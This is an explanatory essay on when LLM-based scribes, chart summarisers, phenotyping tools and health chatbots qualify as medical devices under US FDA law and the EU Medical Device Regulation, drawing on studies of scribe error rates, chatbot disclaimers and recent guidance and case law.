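# When language models that write and read patient records count as medical devices in the United States and the European Union

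## What the tools do and how medical device law is organised

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. Hospitals use LLMs for a growing share of patient paperwork. The models draft visit notes, condense long records into a page, or work out from the free text of a record whether a patient has a particular condition. In both the United States and the European Union, whether such software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to be used for. Handling medical information is not enough by itself, even though a mistake in that information can affect a patient. Two very similar programs can therefore be classified differently.

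These tools can spread quickly once a hospital makes them available. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool that Duke University's health system built to search and summarise its records. Duke made Scout available across the whole system in July 2026, and 1,768 people started using it within 29 days.

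### From speech and records to text

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the process in three stages. First, a microphone picks up the sound in the room and the device converts it into numbers. Speech-recognition software then turns the numbers into a transcript, choosing words that fit both the sound and the usual patterns of language. Many systems also try to identify who was speaking. Finally, the LLM receives the transcript with instructions about the note's format, and repeatedly predicts a likely next piece of text and adds it until it reaches a stopping point. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so if a clinician sees a rash but doesn't mention it aloud, the LLM has no information about it.

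Summarising a chart uses the same mechanism with different input. The software gives the model the text of old notes and an instruction to summarise them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested an early summarising tool from Epic, a large vendor of record systems, at the University of California, San Diego in 2024. It sent the selected notes to GPT-4 with one fixed instruction, and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so for some patients it covered just two notes. Scout is much more elaborate. It searches notes, laboratory results, medications and reports in several steps, and links each claim to the entry it is based on.

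A language model can produce structured data as well as prose. Patient records hold structured data, such as a laboratory value in its own field, and unstructured data, such as letters and free-text notes. If a model is told to read the unstructured data and answer only "yes", "no" or "not stated" when asked whether a patient has diabetes, its answers are structured data that ordinary software can count. Researchers use the term phenotyping for deciding from a patient's record whether the patient has a given condition or trait.

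None of these jobs needs a model made specially for medicine. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe from speech recognition and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o without training the model further, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper for one of its advisory committees in 2024. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers may adapt a single model to many applications, only some of which meet the definition of a device. So knowing which model a product uses is little help in determining the product's legal status.

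### How the output goes wrong

Three kinds of error matter most. The model may add content that nobody said or recorded (hallucination), leave out something important, or attach a true statement to the wrong person, for example by recording a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. It can also mishear words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of Epic's scribe in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic, mentions that the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as *plantenzorg* (plant care). A clinician would easily catch that mistake, but a wrong dose in a fluent sentence is harder to spot.

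*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of errors in scribes' notes. The study put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and a second one, from a different developer, then each tried to refute every important one, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. A physician co-author reviewed a sample of 21 surviving errors and upheld 20. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, where none could have taken place.

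The scribes had no patient records to draw on, which might have kept them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate from about one in three to 24.8%. The standard for counting errors matters more. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%. "One in three" is therefore best read as the result under one fairly strict standard of proof, and a vendor's error rate means little unless the vendor explains how it counted errors.

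Physicians who checked notes from their own visits found fewer errors. In the summer of 2024, physicians trying out a scribe at the University of California, Davis, checked 356 of its draft notes (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included material in 9.3%. In 5.3% they found an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

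Chart summaries fail in much the same ways. The ten physicians in the San Diego test complained of missing information 46 times and of false information five times. In one of those five cases, the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe".

The usual safeguard is that a clinician reads the draft before signing it, but it is unclear how well this works. Of the 960 notes with editing data at Davis, physicians left 14.9% unchanged, though some of those may have needed no changes. Having a second model check the draft helps only partly. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gave AI reviewers pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The reviewers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration. When it was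 an omission, which leaves no text to flag, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

### Four example products

Four imaginary products, all built on the same general-purpose LLM, make the legal tests easier to compare.

- The **note drafter** is an ambient scribe. It listens to a visit and writes up a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs.
- The **chart summariser** works before the visit. It condenses the patient's existing record into a short summary for the clinician who is about to see the patient.
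- The **research phenotyper** goes through the records of many patients and labels each patient as having or not having a given condition, so that researchers can put together the cohort for a study. The labels go to the researchers and not to the patients' clinicians.
- The **patient flagger** produces exactly the same labels, but shows them to clinicians as a sign that a patient may have a disease nobody has diagnosed.

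The research phenotyper and the patient flagger could share every line of code up to the point where the label appears on somebody's screen.

In practice, one product can have many uses. Scout's users gave it 46,485 different instructions to search, summarise, extract data, evaluate and draft notes, and one group at Duke's cancer centre used it to review referrals and screen patients for research. Yeh and colleagues say the tool does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Such statements matter a great deal in device law because they are evidence of intended use.

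### Two legal questions and who answers them

Qualification means deciding whether a product is a medical device, and classification means deciding which risk class a qualifying product falls into. Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, complains that legal scholars have written at length about how EU device law fits with the EU's newer AI Act, when the first question for documentation tools is whether device law applies to them.

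In the United States, whether a product qualifies as a medical device depends on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act's definition of a device includes articles intended for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, but Congress has since excluded certain software functions. The company first decides whether its product qualifies by comparing it with the statute and the FDA's publications. The FDA can disagree and treat the product as a device. The agency has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into classes, so a company usually begins classification by looking for the type that matches its product.

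The EU has no central agency that approves devices. Its main statute on medical devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The manufacturer first decides whether its product is a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs to. For most devices above the lowest class, it must then bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses whether the device meets the requirements. If the two disagree about the class, the national authority where the manufacturer has its registered office decides. National authorities also decide, case by case, whether a product falls under the MDR at all. Because they could reach different decisions about the same product, the European Commission may decide for the whole Union after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national experts.

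### What follows from device status

US medical devices fall into Class I, II or III. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* page lists the requirements, which increase with each class. General controls apply to every class, with exemptions for particular device types. They include registering the manufacturer, listing the product, following good manufacturing practice and reporting adverse events. Class II adds special controls, such as performance standards or special labelling, which the FDA usually writes for one type of device. Class III adds premarket approval.

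There are three main routes to the US market:

- **510(k)**, or premarket notification, is for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble one already lawfully on sale. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to that earlier device, the "predicate".
- **De Novo** classification is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices, and the company has to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself.

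The statute automatically places a new type of device in Class III, even if its risk is low. A De Novo request asks the FDA to put the device in Class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, later products can use that device as their predicate. Most Class II devices need a 510(k) and most Class I devices do not, according to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*.

The EU sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. An annex to the MDR contains the classification rules, and Rule 11 covers software. US and EU classes do not correspond, so a device in US Class II need not be in EU Class IIa or IIb. Once a device has been through the procedure for its class, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on it to indicate that it conforms to the MDR, and the device can then move freely within the Union. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer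 carries out the procedure and applies the mark on its own responsibility, without a notified body.

Some hospitals, such as Duke and Singapore General, have built their own tools. The EU's MDR relaxes some of its rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house, if no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs as well.

### Law, guidance and enforcement discretion

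The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the MDR are binding, but much of what people cite as "the rules" for medical software is guidance, the regulator's published reading of those laws. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. It carries a notice that it represents the agency's "current thinking" and does not bind the FDA or the public. A company may take another approach if that approach satisfies the statute. Guidance can also change much faster than a statute. The current version of this document dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one that the FDA had issued on 6 January.

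The EU's counterpart is MDCG 2019-11, guidance on qualifying and classifying software, which the MDCG revised in June 2025. It does not bind courts either, but manufacturers and notified bodies follow such guidance closely because it is the best available sign of how an authority will treat a product.

Under enforcement discretion, the FDA accepts that a product may well be a device but announces that it does not intend, for now, to enforce the device requirements, because the risk to the public is low. The FDA's 2024 discussion paper suggested that some generative tools that automate simple tasks for health professionals might fall into this group. Such a product looks much like a non-device to a hospital buying software, since the FDA has reviewed neither. But the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion, because it is the agency's own policy, whereas it cannot regulate a function as a device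 by rewriting its guidance if Congress has excluded that function from the definition.

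## How a statement of intended use decides a product's status

A product's purpose may not be obvious from the product itself. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden popsicle stick, which is a food accessory, while an identical stick sold for holding down the tongue during an examination is a medical device. Two copies of one language model can differ in the same way, so regulators need evidence of purpose from outside the product. US and EU law differ on where to look for it.

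### What counts as evidence in the United States

The US definition of a medical device, in section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers instruments, machines and similar articles, including components and accessories. They must be intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, current text 2021) bases intended use on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. This is the intent shown by the evidence, whatever the company's executives privately had in mind. The FDA can use anything the company or its representatives say or write, including labels, advertisements and a salesperson's spoken promise, as well as the product's design and the circumstances in which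 the company distributes it. The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021, but its explanation of the rule, quoted in the law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), describes this as longstanding policy. If the note drafter's screen had a panel for ranked diagnoses, the panel would be evidence even if no brochure mentioned it.

The outcome is less clear when a company knows that customers use its product for something it never advertised. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts that the FDA proposed in 2015 to delete the provision on a company's knowledge, then kept it in the 2017 version of the rule, which caused an uproar. Under the compromise reached in 2021, a use that the company knows about can still be evidence of intent. But if a device already has FDA authorisation, or is exempt from premarket notification, the FDA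 will not infer a new intended use solely from the company's knowledge that health care providers use the device that way.

That protection applies only to devices with a recognised regulatory status, and only to use by health care providers, not patients. A scribe whose maker says it isn't a device has no such status. On the regulation's wording, then, the maker could not rely on the protection if it knew that clinicians were using the scribe to suggest diagnoses. This wouldn't automatically make the scribe a device, because the regulation provides only that such circumstances "may" show intent.

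### What counts as evidence in the European Union

Under Article 2(12) of the European Union's MDR, a device's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's own assessment of the clinical evidence). Unlike the US regulation, the definition doesn't mention design, circumstances of sale or knowledge of how customers behave. On its own, it seems to let a manufacturer keep a product outside the MDR by wording these statements carefully.

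In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice added an objective element in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank plastic wristbands for identifying hospital patients. According to *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the manufacturer had promoted them by citing statistics on medical errors and saying that wristbands help staff check that the right patient gets the right drug, at the right dose and time and by the right route. A German trade association argued that this promotion made the wristbands medical devices.

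The court disagreed for two reasons. First, only statements about the use of the product itself count towards its intended purpose, and the manufacturer had described that use solely as identifying patients. The safety statistics were background meant to promote sales. Second, a product must be objectively capable of performing one of the medical functions that the MDR lists, and a blank wristband, like a name badge, can only identify its wearer.

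US law lets the FDA establish a product's intended use from any of several kinds of evidence, while EU law requires both a stated medical purpose and a medical function. Suppose a company advertises the note drafter as a diagnostic aid when it only transcribes. In the United States, the advertisement could be enough to make the product a device. In the EU, the product would not be a device because it lacks a medical function, although the company might face a claim for misleading advertising.

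The law is less settled when software has a medical function but its maker doesn't state a medical purpose. In the United States, the product's design and circumstances can establish the purpose instead. For the EU, *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026), by the law firm Heuking, describes the function test as a corrective in both directions, which also stops manufacturers from escaping the MDR by leaving out any mention of a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke similarly warns that deleting medical language won't take a product outside the MDR if it meets the definition. But the court considered only a product without a medical function, and if both conditions must hold, a maker's silence might seem to leave one unmet. The court's instruction to read the manufacturer's material from the recipient's perspective is probably the best way to reconcile these points.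 If the instructions for use describe a feature that any doctor would recognise as diagnostic, the manufacturer has stated a medical purpose, whatever it calls the feature.

Once a product is a device, its maker's claims must stay within the stated purpose. Article 7 of the European Union's MDR prohibits misleading claims, including any suggestion that the device has uses beyond those covered by its conformity assessment.

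### Five wordings for the note drafter

The table shows how these tests apply to five descriptions of the note drafter, assuming in each case that the software does exactly what is described. The US column is based only on the basic definition, without the exclusions Congress has made for software.

| Wording | EU | US definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Transcribes the visit" | Not a device | Not met |
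| "Drafts a structured note for the clinician to edit and sign" | Probably not a device | Probably not met |
| "Better notes mean fewer missed diagnoses" | Probably not a device | Arguable |
| "Highlights abnormal findings that need follow-up" | Probably a device | Probably met |
| "Identifies likely diagnoses" | Device | Met |

The words "transcribes" and "drafts" describe handling what people have already said. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device*, which applies the wristband judgment to AI tools, suggests that a scribe can count as administrative if it transcribes a consultation, structures the note or drafts a referral letter, depending on its claims and its actual function. Heuking reaches the same conclusion about scribes that offer no decision support. These are law firms' readings, though, and an LLM that drafts a note also selects what to leave out. The maker of TORTUS, a British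 scribe that transcribes consultations, extracts the clinically relevant information and arranges it into notes and letters, has declared it a Class I medical device under British law.

The claim about missed diagnoses shows how differently the US and the EU treat advertising. The claim doesn't describe how the software works, so under the wristband judgment it looks like sales background. The US regulation doesn't distinguish between sales background and descriptions of how a product works. It treats advertising as evidence of intent, and a promise to prevent missed diagnoses is close to the statute's wording about diagnosis and prevention.

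"Highlights abnormal findings" changes the answer because the software now classifies what the patient said as normal or abnormal. "Identifies likely diagnoses" goes further, and both identifying a condition and ranking possible diagnoses are on Sidley's list of functions that tend to make a tool a device. This wording also meets the US definition of a device. However, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the law firm AGG's summary of the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software that offers clinicians a list of possible diagnoses can still avoid device status if it meets the statutory criteria for decision support. The same wording could therefore describe a device in the EU but not in the United States.

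### Why language models strain the test

The law assumes that a manufacturer decides what its product will do and then describes it. With an LLM, the user also decides much of what the product does. If the note drafter has a box for typed instructions, a clinician can ask it to shorten the note and then ask what might be causing the patient's rash. The manufacturer may never have planned for the second request, but the model will probably answer it.

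Small changes in phrasing can also affect whether software counts as a device. Marsfeldt and colleagues imagine a patient who asks a chatbot to confirm that he should take his anticoagulant in the morning. If the chatbot replies that his record says noon, it has retrieved a stored fact. If it replies, "No, you are supposed to take that at noon", it has corrected his treatment, which may support treating it as a device. An LLM could give either answer from the same record, and its maker does not choose which one it gives each time.

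Marsfeldt and colleagues deal with this by looking at the product's intended role as a whole. An occasional stray answer doesn't change a product's status, but repeated departures from the stated purpose may show that the maker has mischaracterised it. This seems sensible, but they don't say how many departures are too many, and a tool that strays in one answer out of a thousand will stray very often if a whole hospital system uses it.

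Under the US regulation, a seller that intends an article for different uses from those its supplier intended must label it for the new uses. So if a company turns a general-purpose model into the patient flagger, its own claims count, and the model developer's statement that the model isn't for medical use is no defence. This rule reduces the problem of one model having many uses, but the model's general abilities raise a harder one. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that, even when a model is adapted to one medical task, these abilities conflict with the way the MDR handles risk, which requires the provider to define, estimate and control the risks.

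Updates can change a product's purpose after it goes on sale. The US regulation expressly accounts for this, and EU guidance warns that changes to medical software may affect whether it qualifies as a device and in which class, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*. But a scribe's maker may not control these updates. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models through their developers' programming interfaces, and only five came with a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed. Developers could update some of the others without notice.

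### "Not for diagnosis"

The most common way to limit intended use is a disclaimer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was designed to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Whether such a disclaimer determines a product's status depends partly on how the software behaves.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Gary Weissman and colleagues tested whether written instructions could keep GPT-4 and Llama 3 within the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device. When presented with clinical scenarios, both models readily gave device-like advice across a range of them. This shows that a written instruction can fail, but newer models have since replaced these two, so it doesn't show how often such instructions fail today.

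A newer and much larger study, published by Flathers and colleagues in November 2026, addresses a slightly different question. They wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions, with a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, or a person describing themselves. They paired each version with five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication. They ran every combination three times on each of 41 models, which produced 35,055 answers. They did not instruct the models to limit their answers, so the study measures default behaviour and does not repeat Weissman's test.

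The answers contained many specific treatments, but only 11% included a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 14% in answers to caregivers and patients and 6% in answers to clinicians. Twenty-one models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. Advice to consult a professional appeared in 85% of answers, but this figure is less reliable because an AI model did the counting, and it found such advice more often than people did in a sample that both checked.

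The content of the answers also varied with who seemed to be asking. When models mentioned antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 cases with clinicians and 4 of 82 with caregivers and patients. A clinician who uses a general chatbot is therefore more likely than a caregiver or patient to get output that resembles a treatment plan, and less likely to see a disclaimer with it.

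Disclaimers seem to have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, not advice to see a doctor. According to the research firm EMARKETER, the share of answers with such a statement fell from 26% for 2022 models to 1% for 2025 models. The questions differed from those of Flathers and colleagues and included medical images, so the later figure of 11% does not show that disclaimers have become more common again.

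Neither the absence of a disclaimer nor its presence on every answer decides whether a product is a medical device. In US law, the FDA can weigh a disclaimer against the company's other statements and the product's design. In the EU, a disclaimer on the label or in the instructions is part of the manufacturer's data, but so are advertisements, which may contradict it. A disclaimer carries the most weight when the product is actually limited in the way it describes. Marsfeldt and colleagues, for example, think general disclaimers may be enough to deal with the risks of general wellbeing advice, but not those of a chatbot for managing a disease.

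### Whether general chatbots need approval

In 2023 Stephen Gilbert, a specialist in medical device regulation at Dresden, and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that LLM chatbots require approval as medical devices. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025), which Gilbert co-wrote, makes the narrower argument that device law should cover LLMs that provide therapy-like functions, because what the software does matters more than what its maker calls it.

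*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is a medical device under US law. Martin and Peile start with evidence that the intended-use regulation allows: OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health, and ChatGPT Health takes in users' medical records and offers to help them understand test results. They argue that if nothing in the design stops people from using it to diagnose themselves, that absence is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

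Both legal systems start with a product's intended purpose, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot states no medical one. Similarly, a search engine's owner knows that it answers questions about symptoms but does not state a medical purpose for it. Marsfeldt and colleagues put general-purpose chatbots outside the MDR for this reason. Hauglid and Mahler (2023), in *Doctor Chatbot*, had earlier read the EU rules as excluding software whose intended use is too generic. Neither paper treats this as proof that such tools are safe, and Hauglid and Mahler wrote theirs because they thought some risky systems could escape regulation.

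The reply works well for an ordinary chatbot. Martin and Peile's inference from missing safeguards to intent is weak there, since it would cover almost any tool that can discuss medicine. The reply is much weaker for a product that has "Health" in its name and invites people to upload their records, because the maker has chosen a medical setting and built features for it, and a one-line disclaimer has to outweigh both. Even so, the FDA was leaving such chatbots unregulated when Martin and Peile wrote in May 2026.

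Thousands of small products built on general models fall between these two cases. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots from September 2024. Of these, 59% were presented in their name or description as a medical expert, such as a doctor, therapist or nurse, and none had approval in the EU, the United States or Australia. Marsfeldt and colleagues think a title like "AI doctor" does not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device if it only gives general information. They may be right about function, but a name is also a promotional statement by the maker, and both legal systems count such statements as evidence of intended use.

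### The British workshop on intended purpose

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), discussed these problems at a workshop on 5 February 2026 as part of the AI Airlock, its programme for using real products to work through how AI devices should be regulated. The participants came from industry, the health service, universities and MHRA, and discussed only products based on LLMs. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views and is explicitly not the agency's policy.

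They tried to identify wording that implies a medical purpose. Their examples included the verbs "analyse", "assess", "diagnose" and "screen", the nouns "disease" and "abnormality", and outputs that tell users about a change of dose or treatment. They accepted that no single word settles the question. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually a lifestyle tip, but they thought it could be medical advice for patients taking obesity drugs.

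The participants also thought that the output "You have this disease" points towards a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" does not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This is one of their less convincing suggestions. A developer could make a model always say "may" with one line of instructions, and a worried patient would probably react to both sentences in much the same way. The suggestion also fits badly with their view that a product's status should depend on its actual functionality and risks, not on stated intent or a simple disclaimer alone.

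Numan, a digital health provider and one of two companies that brought real products, treats its AI health coach as a wellness tool. It wanted to add personal explanations of blood test results. The participants thought the coach would approach the boundary between a wellness tool and a medical device once it began interpreting an individual's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. ChatGPT Health offers something very similar.

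TORTUS asked when documentation becomes decision support, which would probably put a scribe in a higher risk class. The participants gave no exact dividing line, but they pointed out that connecting a scribe more deeply to the patient record could make its errors more serious. They also worried that clinicians may stop checking a scribe's notes as it proves accurate. The wording "for the clinician to edit and sign" therefore describes a safeguard that may weaken with use.

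To keep products within their stated purpose, the participants preferred technical limits to disclaimers. A maker could, for instance, restrict the software to predefined tasks or switch off diagnostic output in a tool that isn't meant for clinical use. They suggested that makers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how the maker keeps it from becoming one. But they also saw that strict limits could backfire, because users who can't get an answer from a regulated tool can put the same question to a general chatbot without such limits.

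## US exclusions for administrative and record-keeping software

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes five kinds of software function from the US definition of a medical device: administrative support of a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the handling of test and device data, and some clinical decision support. A function that fits one of these exclusions is generally not a device, even if it would otherwise meet the basic definition. The exclusions for administration, records and data matter most for documentation tools.

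The exclusions apply to each function separately, so a single record system can contain both excluded functions and devices. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) explains how the agency interprets the exclusions. It remains FDA policy, but the agency stopped updating it in September 2022, so it offers little direct guidance on LLMs.

### What Congress excluded

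The administrative exclusion, paragraph (A), covers billing and claims, appointment schedules, admissions, inventory, laboratory workflow and similar work. Clinical notes are not on the list, although the word "including" shows that the list is not complete. Software that analyzes data can still qualify, since some of the listed work requires analysis, such as predicting future use of services from past claims. A maker that can describe its scribe as administrative support therefore has the easiest way to avoid regulation under device law.

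A good argument against reading paragraph (A) that broadly is that Congress wrote a separate exclusion for patient records and attached conditions to it. If writing a clinical note counted as administrative support, makers of record software could avoid those conditions by relying on paragraph (A).

The records exclusion, paragraph (C), covers software that serves as electronic patient records, to the extent that it transfers, stores, converts or displays "the equivalent of a paper medical chart". It has three conditions:

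- Health care professionals, or people working under their supervision, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records.
- The records are part of health information technology certified under a federal programme.
- The function is "not intended to interpret or analyze patient records" for the purpose of diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition.

The condition on interpretation is the hardest one for an LLM to meet, but it rules out only interpretation or analysis that serves one of the listed medical purposes. Software that analyses a chart to work out what to charge for a visit doesn't breach it.

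The data exclusion, paragraph (D), covers transferring, storing, converting and displaying laboratory results and other device data, along with health professionals' findings about them. Its limit is stricter on paper, because a function loses the exclusion if its maker intends it to interpret or analyse the data, results and findings, whatever the purpose. In the FDA's example, the workflow and data-transfer functions of laboratory information systems are not devices, but a function that analyses data from a medical device and flags a value as out of range can be.

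Software outside these three exclusions is a device only if it meets the basic definition. Even then, it may qualify for the separate exclusion for decision support, which allows some analysis if the software meets four criteria.

Congress also let the FDA bring excluded record-keeping functions back under device law. To do so, the agency must find that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and must give notice and take comments before it issues a final order.

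### Certified record systems

The US Department of Health and Human Services runs the voluntary certification programme mentioned in paragraph (C). Outside organisations assess products against criteria that the department adopts, according to the FDA. Some federal, state and private programmes encourage or require health care providers to use certified systems.

It is unclear how this condition applies to a separate scribe that writes into a hospital's certified record system. The statute refers to records that are part of certified technology, and the finished note ends up in such a system. But the FDA describes the condition as if the software function itself needs certification, and an uncertified scribe would not meet the condition on that reading. This matters little in practice for now, because the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when certification is the only missing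 condition. The scribe's maker would still be relying on enforcement discretion, which the agency can withdraw.

A certification rule published in January 2024, known as HTI-1, required developers of certified systems to give users information about the predictive models they supplied, including how the developers had built and tested them. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health IT. The proposal would affect how much a hospital can learn about a model, but not whether the model's function is a device. Certification doesn't settle that question either, since a certified record system may contain functions that meet the device definition.

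### Where an LLM starts to interpret

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is thirsty all the time and gets up twice a night to urinate. Her chart contains a high blood sugar result from last year. Neither she nor the doctor mentions diabetes.

Software that transcribes a visit displays what was said as text, which is close to storing and displaying a record. The FDA lists apps that record a clinical conversation and send the recording to the patient as software that is not a device. Speech recognition can get words wrong, but its purpose is to reproduce what people said.

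The software might then write "polydipsia" (excessive thirst) and "nocturia" (urination at night) under a heading for the patient's history. The FDA's definition of software that only handles device data describes format conversion as following "a preset specification". A note template specifies the headings in advance, and paper charts have such headings too, which is a reason to call this format conversion. But the LLM determines from the text which sentence belongs under which heading and whether "thirsty all the time" should become "polydipsia".

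That wording concerns data from devices, so it is only weak evidence of how the FDA would treat notes. The maker could also reasonably argue that even if sorting sentences involves some interpretation, the purpose is to write a record, and paragraph (C) rules out only interpretation for diagnosis, treatment and the other medical purposes.

In 2019 the FDA revised an example about software for managing immunisations, replacing "assessing the need for immunization" with "documenting the need". It explained that it meant the example to illustrate a patient record, not decision support. By the same reasoning, a scribe is documenting when it writes down the doctor's conclusion but assessing when it produces its own.

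Summarising is harder to classify because a summary has to leave things out. The doctor may not think of diabetes if the chart summariser omits last year's blood sugar result, but probably will if the result appears at the top. Both choices involve a judgement about what matters for this patient's care, which is difficult to describe as merely displaying a chart.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support suggests that the agency sees some summaries as more than display. The guidance says that software that only displays or prints information under the records or data exclusions is not decision support, but it lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the kinds of decision support that can avoid device status. Its two examples are software that recommends assessments before a patient's discharge and software that gathers possible care instructions for the discharge papers.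 Both do more than condense old notes, so a plain summary could still count as either display or decision support.

Coding a visit for billing may take more interpretation than writing the note, because the software has to match what happened to a fixed set of categories. Yet of all these tasks, it is the most clearly excluded from regulation as a medical device, because the purpose of the analysis matters more than its difficulty, and Congress named claims and billing information in the administrative exclusion.

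A billing code can mislead if it later appears in the clinical record as a fact about the patient. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) describes a study that checked diagnosis codes for 669 eye patients against their medical records. The codes were highly accurate for conditions such as glaucoma and cataracts but poor for others, including blindness and low vision. If a maker offered billing codes to clinicians as a guide to a patient's conditions, the codes would have a new purpose, and the administrative exclusion would no longer fit well.

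Finally, the software might add "possible type 2 diabetes" to the patient's problem list. If the maker designed it to suggest problems that nobody has mentioned, it is interpreting the record for diagnosis, and paragraph (C) no longer applies. But if the LLM occasionally invents such an entry while drafting a note, that is a defect in a documentation tool and doesn't prove a diagnostic purpose.

The exclusions depend on the software's purpose and don't require it to be reliable. An AI scribe that sometimes invents diagnoses can therefore stay outside device law, while a tool designed to suggest diagnoses has to pass another test, even if it is accurate.

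### What the FDA has said about documentation

The FDA has commented on documentation software in several documents, but the comment most favourable to scribe makers comes second-hand. In January 2026 the law firm Covington wrote that the FDA had previously signalled that certain functions that "facilitat[e] clinical documentation" count as administrative support and would not need to meet the criteria for decision support. Covington did not say which functions these were, and the word "certain" means the FDA could treat others differently.

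The chapter on administrative support in the FDA's December 2024 report includes life sciences experts' view that AI is promising for producing first drafts of administrative documents for people to review, but not yet for independent analysis. It also mentions generative AI that drafts replies to patients' messages. In the study cited there, the drafts increased the time physicians spent reading messages and the length of the replies, but did not change the time spent replying.

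A reply to a patient can easily contain medical advice, so calling it administrative support seems lenient. However, the report is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a scribe. The agency was relaying what experts and a member of the public had told it, and it warned that including a product did not mean it had decided the product had no device functions.

The January 2026 guidance gives the more concrete example of software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on this function. At a town hall that March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff explained that the function fails only the criterion on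 recommendations, because it offers a single answer where only one is clinically appropriate. If the software also analysed the image, the FDA would oversee it as a device.

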